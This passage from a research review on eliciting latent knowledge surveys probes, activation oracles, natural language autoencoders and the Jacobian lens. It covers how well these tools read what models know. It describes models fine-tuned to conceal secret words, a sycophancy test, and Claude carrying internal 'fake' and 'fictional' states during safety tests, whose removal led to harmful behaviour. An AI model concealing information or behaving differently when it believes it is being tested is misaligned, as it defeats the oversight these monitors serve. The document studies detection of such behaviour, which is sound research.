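|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | Bob's | 0.53 | 0.89 | 89% |
| Alice's easiest quarter | Bob's hardest quarter | 0.53 | 0.87 | 75% |

The second row is closer to ELK, where people can label only the easy cases. The average combines tasks with very different results. The same method recovered 92% of the gap for hemispheres but only 40% for a set of science questions.

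Probes on the middle layers usually kept giving the correct answer when the model gave Bob's, but some probes on later layers matched the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore propose using the earliest layer where a probe does almost as well on its training task as at the best layer. This rule resembles ARC's idea of preferring upstream variables, and researchers can apply it without seeing any of Bob's prompts.

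The later layers still contained the correct answer. A probe on the final layer trained with correct labels for Bob's prompts reached 0.862, compared with 0.867 on Alice's. Labels from Alice's prompts alone didn't determine which of the two signals a probe would pick up.

### Where the model keeps each person's answer

Before the experiments, Mallen and colleagues set out three hypotheses about what the models might contain:

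- Context-dependent knowledge: the network represents a person's answer only when that person is in the prompt. Nobody could then read the truth directly from the activations on Bob's prompts.
- Context-independent knowledge: the network represents both answers, whichever name is in the prompt.
- The "chameleon": the network always represents the truth, or the view of some typical person, and adjusts it to suit the name in the prompt.

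The results count against the first hypothesis, at least for most tasks. Probes trained on Bob's answers also tended to keep tracking Bob's answers when the prompt named Alice. Mallen and colleagues take the two results together as strong evidence for context-independent knowledge, since a chameleon would not be expected to represent Bob's answer on Alice's prompts.

However, Bob's rules are simple. A model may represent that a city is in the east, or that a sentence contains "not", for reasons unrelated to Bob, and a probe for Bob's opinions could be detecting that feature instead. The evidence that the model represents the correct answer on Bob's prompts is stronger than the evidence that it separately represents Bob's opinions.

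The main gap for ELK is that Alice is always right, like the attentive reader of the false-belief stories, so the experiment can't separate the truth from what a well-informed person believes. The name in the prompt also indicates when the model should make mistakes. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model could instead always use one mechanism that gives true answers wherever people can check them and false ones elsewhere.

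They also tried to detect Bob's errors without working out the right answers. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the pattern of outputs was on harder ones. Using the best probes, this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It was almost perfect on most arithmetic tasks but weaker on tasks where the model had barely learned Bob's mistake, which suggests that it detected more than his name. Such a detector could warn people not to trust the SmartVault's video, but it couldn't tell them where the diamond was.

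### Measurements that someone could falsify

The quirky models have no equivalent of the vault's camera. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced tests for that part of the problem. Researchers train models to predict several measurements of an outcome, then train a detector on cases where the measurements are right. They test whether the detector still identifies the outcome when the measurements are wrong.

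Mallen and colleagues note that these models were not trained on the true outcome. If a detector fails, it may have missed the model's estimate of the outcome, or the model may not have had one. The quirky models improve on this because they have learned the correct answers for Alice. An even better test would use a model that demonstrably tracks the outcome and also predicts false measurements. Roger and colleagues called for better benchmarks, and for experiments that train an agent and measure success more directly.

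### Oracles that answer questions about activations

A probe answers one fixed question. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *activation oracle*, which is much closer to ARC's reporter because it answers questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. Researchers make one by fine-tuning a copy of the "target" model whose activations it will read. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder words followed by a question, and researchers add the target's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholder positions.

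The training set has about a million examples. In some, the oracle answers questions about instructions the target received, and in others it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In about 60%, it predicts the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. They also tested models that had learned invented facts about fictional people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food. Given only the activations from "My name is Maria Silva", oracles for three open models answered questions about these facts correctly about 14% of the time, up from 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached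 35%.

These facts were not in the input text, and the oracles had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. But Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrongly without indicating uncertainty, and that they don't show how they reached an answer.

An oracle is translating if it gets its answer from the target's internal state. It could instead use the activations to reconstruct the target's input text and then work out the answer from that text, which researchers call *text inversion*. Or it could use facts it learned in training, since it is a language model itself. In the last two cases it is a self-reasoning reporter, even if it reasons better than a person would.

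### Reading the state or reconstructing the text

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tried to separate these sources in earlier systems that put activations into words. They call information *privileged* if it is available from a model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs. Their main experiments used two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains a second model to answer questions about the target model's activations.

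They first gave the second model the original text instead of the activations. On six kinds of factual question used in earlier evaluations, such as a country's currency, the Llama version of LIT averaged 64% with activations, and an ordinary Llama model also averaged 64% with only the text. For Ministral, the averages were 61% with activations and 68% with text. High scores on these questions were therefore not evidence that LIT read privileged information from the activations.

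Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. This method was right about currencies 82% of the time, against 79% for LIT, and about athletes' sports 76% of the time, against 84% for LIT. Reconstructing the text was therefore feasible and could account for most of LIT's success, though this doesn't prove that LIT worked that way.

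The third experiment used fictional people whose details only the target had learned. When each person's country fitted their name, LIT identified it 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the countries before training the target, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, so it seems to have been guessing from the name. With invented names and invented answers, it scored zero on every question.

They also reversed the test, so that the second model had learned about the fictional people and the target had not. LIT still gave the "right" answers 12–45% of the time, depending on the question. The target had no knowledge of these people to translate, so the answers must have come from the second model's knowledge or from guessing.

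The activation oracles scored 14% on fictional people, which is better than LIT's results on the shuffled data, so broader training may help. But with a score that low, the oracles could often be guessing or failing to read information that is in the activations.

### The same words with a different state

A more direct test keeps the text the same and changes the target's internal state, which corresponds to changing D while holding V fixed in the vault. Text inversion would give the same answer before and after the change, but a direct translator's answer would differ if the relevant estimate had changed.

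Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, did this with a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B. Some problems gave all the necessary information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool, while others left something out and gave only the pool's area. They took neutral phrases from the model's reasoning on complete problems, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted them into its reasoning on incomplete ones. They then gave the oracle only the activations for those phrases and asked it whether the model was missing information.

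The oracle answered "yes" for 59% of the phrases in complete problems and 57% of the same phrases in incomplete problems. It gave the same answer in 53 of 54 pairs. We would expect this if the oracle recovered only the words, or if the activations for these phrases contained no trace of the missing information. A probe on the same activations would make the result easier to interpret.

In another test, Jakkli and colleagues edited a model's earlier reasoning to give it a different reason to change its mind, but kept the words they examined the same. The oracle gave the new reason in 8 of 15 cases, each time repeating a keyword that appeared just before the examined words.

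A later experiment had the opposite result. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned from the same base to conceal different words. Researchers gave the models identical messages and used a system trained only on the base model to describe their activations in words. The system gave a different answer for each model. Text inversion cannot explain the difference, because the text was the same.

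Both results can be right. A word that fine-tuning has built into a model may affect its activations almost everywhere, whereas uncertainty about a swimming pool may be faint and short-lived. Jakkli and colleagues similarly suggest that models fine-tuned for such tests may be unusually easy to read. They found that oracles could detect a very slight artificial push towards talking like a pirate before it had any visible effect on the text. So at least some of these reporters depend on the target's internal state, but so far the best evidence concerns strong, persistent signals that researchers added.

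### Better oracles and new blind spots

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that some of the poor results came from how the oracles were trained and scored. They had another language model split a target's reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. This makes text inversion less useful to the oracle. This and other changes raised the score on their new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They still call the capability gains marginal and say that the oracles hallucinate frequently.

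They also found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, where a model adjusts its answer to please the user, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability in sycophantic cases than in others, with an AUROC of 0.83. An oracle can therefore extract information that doesn't show in its stated answer. However, Jakkli and colleagues had reported about 0.55 to 0.60 on the same kind of scale for different prompts, so a bias towards "No" may not fully explain their result.

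Agreement between repeated answers is another useful sign that an answer is correct. On the secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least 8 of 10 attempts agreed, they kept answers in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. Requiring agreement reduces random errors, but it doesn't show where an answer comes from.

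We might expect an oracle to improve if it trained on activations from the very model it has to examine. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the reverse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words and trained an oracle on each. These are the results for the models that gave helpful hints and had no other material in their fine-tuning:

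| Oracle's training | Named the hidden word |
|---|---|
| Original model, with no secret | 94% |
| Models hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effects of training from different layers and traced the failure to the later part of the oracle, where it turns what it has read into an answer. The oracles may have failed because the hidden word was present in every training example, so it never helped them tell one example from another. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse to discuss their secret, which were harder for every oracle to read.

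*Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe …*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar problem. An oracle built from a model that already had an unusual behaviour rarely identified that behaviour. This matters for ELK because the easiest way to make a reporter is to adapt the predictor, and there may be no earlier version of the predictor without the relevant knowledge or behaviour.

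These failures fit neither of ARC's descriptions. The oracle leaves out the word, but not because a person would fail to notice it. We can still say definitely what the oracle left out, because the word is inside the oracle and missing from its answer.

### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Oracles learn partly from labelled answers, so they may learn what the labeller believes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses no labelled answers in the main stage of training. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction close to the original. The systems built for three Claude models reproduced 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

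ARC had considered a similar idea and objected that the two models could learn a shared code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. They first train both models on ordinary text summaries, then penalise the describer for drifting too far from its starting point. In practice the descriptions stay readable, though that doesn't rule out a code.

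The researchers tested whether the descriptions matched something the target model used. Claude Opus 4.6, the target, was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then converted both versions back into activations. Adding the difference to the target's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured part of the plan, though not all of it.

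The descriptions also contain false details. If the text is about a royal dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more reliable.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) splits the task between two models. The first turns an activation into text without seeing any question, so it can't adjust its output to suit the question. The second answers questions from that text alone. But if the first model recovers only the target model's input text, the second has to do its own reasoning to answer, so the whole system is still not a direct translator.

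### Which internal states a model can put into words

So far the reporter has been a separate model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site, asks which of a model's internal states feed its own reports. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the words the model produces, now or later. Averaged over 1,000 prompts, this gives a matrix J:

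J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer).

Applying J to an activation, and then the model's normal method of choosing words, gives a ranked list of the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to use. The model isn't necessarily about to write these words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted, but the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "consciousness".

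These word-related states form a small part of the model's activity. The researchers found them mainly in the middle layers. In the early layers the lens gives noise, and in the last layers the states are tied to the next word. When the researchers suppressed these word-related states, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

For ELK, this suggests that questioning a predictor may miss estimates that affect its forecast but aren't in a form it can report. A separate reporter might still find them. The lens can also miss information, because its basic form covers only concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. It would be least useful where the predictor's categories have no human name.

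The lens can also reveal states that don't appear in the model's output. In some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional" when the output did not mention being tested. Removing those states sometimes led to harmful behaviour that had not appeared before, so they were affecting what the model did.

Another experiment trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the new internal states largely reversed the improvement. If a reporter shares weights with the predictor, training the reporter could likewise change the predictor's estimates, which the reporter is supposed to report.

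### Which limits better experiments could remove

Several of these tools can find information that the network doesn't use. Mallen and colleagues tested for this by reflecting a model's activations to the opposite side of a probe's dividing line, so that a "true" reading became "false". Logistic regression recovered 68% of the gap in the easy-to-hard test, and a simpler method, which takes the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, recovered 69%. But reflecting along the simpler method's direction changed the model's answers far more, which couldn't have been predicted from the probes' accuracy. This is a practical problem, because researchers can follow a probe with an intervention to check whether the network uses the information.

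A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than its intended target. Bersia and Gaintseva trained and tested their probes on the same fine-tuned secret-keeping models, and they note that the probes might therefore have identified the model rather than the hidden word. Testing the probes on newly trained models would reduce this problem.

Misleading interventions are partly a practical problem. When Mallen and colleagues reflected activations in early layers, the models' answers became almost random, probably because the change produced states the models never normally reach. Researchers can address this by using more natural changes and checking several layers. But false connections, like the one between gender and the verb in *Parasite Features*, also raise a question of principle, because researchers can't determine from more data which directions count as independent parts of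 the network.

Even in principle, several explanations of an activation can be equally good. The Jacobian lens has more word directions than an activation has dimensions, so there are many ways to break an activation into words. Suppose the direction for "replica" equaled the sum of the directions for "diamond" and "fake". The same activation could then be described as one unit of "replica" or as one unit each of "diamond" and "fake". Adding "replica" would have the same effect as adding the other two, so no experiment on that activation could decide between the descriptions. The researchers prefer descriptions that use few words, but they acknowledge that the number allowed is somewhat arbitrary, and here the choice could change the answer about the diamond.

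Researchers also can't always know the right answers. Mallen and colleagues knew the right sums, and Karvonen and colleagues knew the secret words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude suspected a test, but couldn't observe its beliefs to confirm them. They checked instead that the signs were more common in test transcripts than in real use, and that they became rarer when the tests were more realistic. Staging cases that mislead the labellers would help, but when nobody understands the tampering, researchers have no known answer to compare with the reporter's.
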